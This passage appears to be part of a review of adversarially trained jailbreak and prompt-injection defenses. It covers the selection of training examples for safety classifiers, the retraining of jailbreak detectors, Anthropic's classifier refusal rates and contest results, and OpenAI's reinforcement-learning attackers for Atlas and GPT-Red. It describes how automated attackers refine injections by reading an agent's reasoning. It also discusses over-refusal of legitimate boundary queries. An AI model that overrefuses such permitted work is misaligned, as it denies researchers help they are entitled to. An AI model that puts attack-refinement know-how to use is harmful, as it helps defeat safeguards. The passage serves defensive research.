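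The developers also tested which examples to keep for training. They call an example hard if the current classifier gets it wrong at least once in eight tries or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. On the gambling threat, training on hard examples alone gave an F1 of 90.1 and false alarms on 8.8% of harmless queries. Adding some easy examples, mostly with the label the classifier already handled better, raised F1 to 98.6 and cut false alarms to 1.5%. On role-play, the difference in F1 was also about nine points. DuoGuard adds only the variants its classifier gets wrong. Its seed data include plenty of easy examples, but few of them may resemble the new attacks.

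The classifier's F1 on six general test sets stayed about level over the six updates, so the new training did not noticeably worsen its general performance. Ming and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for live traffic, which would affect users most.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured the value of retraining at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A detector trained on one month of data and never updated caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks, while a regularly retrained one caught 99.7%, whether it was retrained on correct labels or its own predictions. But when the detector started with only a week of data, retraining on its own predictions worked less well. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% with correct labels. Training a detector on its own predictions can't correct its confident mistakes, which are the ones an adversarial loop is designed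 to find.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published the clearest figures for classifiers on production traffic. According to its February 2025 announcement, the first prototype of its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests, a problem that an updated version largely fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a shadow deployment of the later cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system's verdicts were recorded but did not affect users. The cascade would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

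That figure and *DARWIN*'s 20% on JBB-Benign measure different things. Most live queries are nowhere near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a system can have a very low refusal rate overall and still refuse many of the chemists and security researchers whose work is close to that boundary.

Anthropic tests its classifiers mainly against human attackers. It reports that participants in a public contest, which offered rewards for breaking the first-generation classifiers, found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful questions. Against the later system, attackers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

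OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the agent in its Atlas browser against an attacker that learns by reinforcement. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the resulting attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.

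OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger attacker trained alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI then used its injections to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios outside its own training, GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers, so its skill was not limited to the models it had trained with. The best-known defensive result, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, is weaker evidence about unseen attacks because the model had trained on that attacker's work. OpenAI says it also tested for needless refusals and found no loss of normal capabilities, but it gives no refusal rates.

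Both of OpenAI's posts concern models that resist attacks themselves. Neither mentions using the attacks to train a separate safety classifier.
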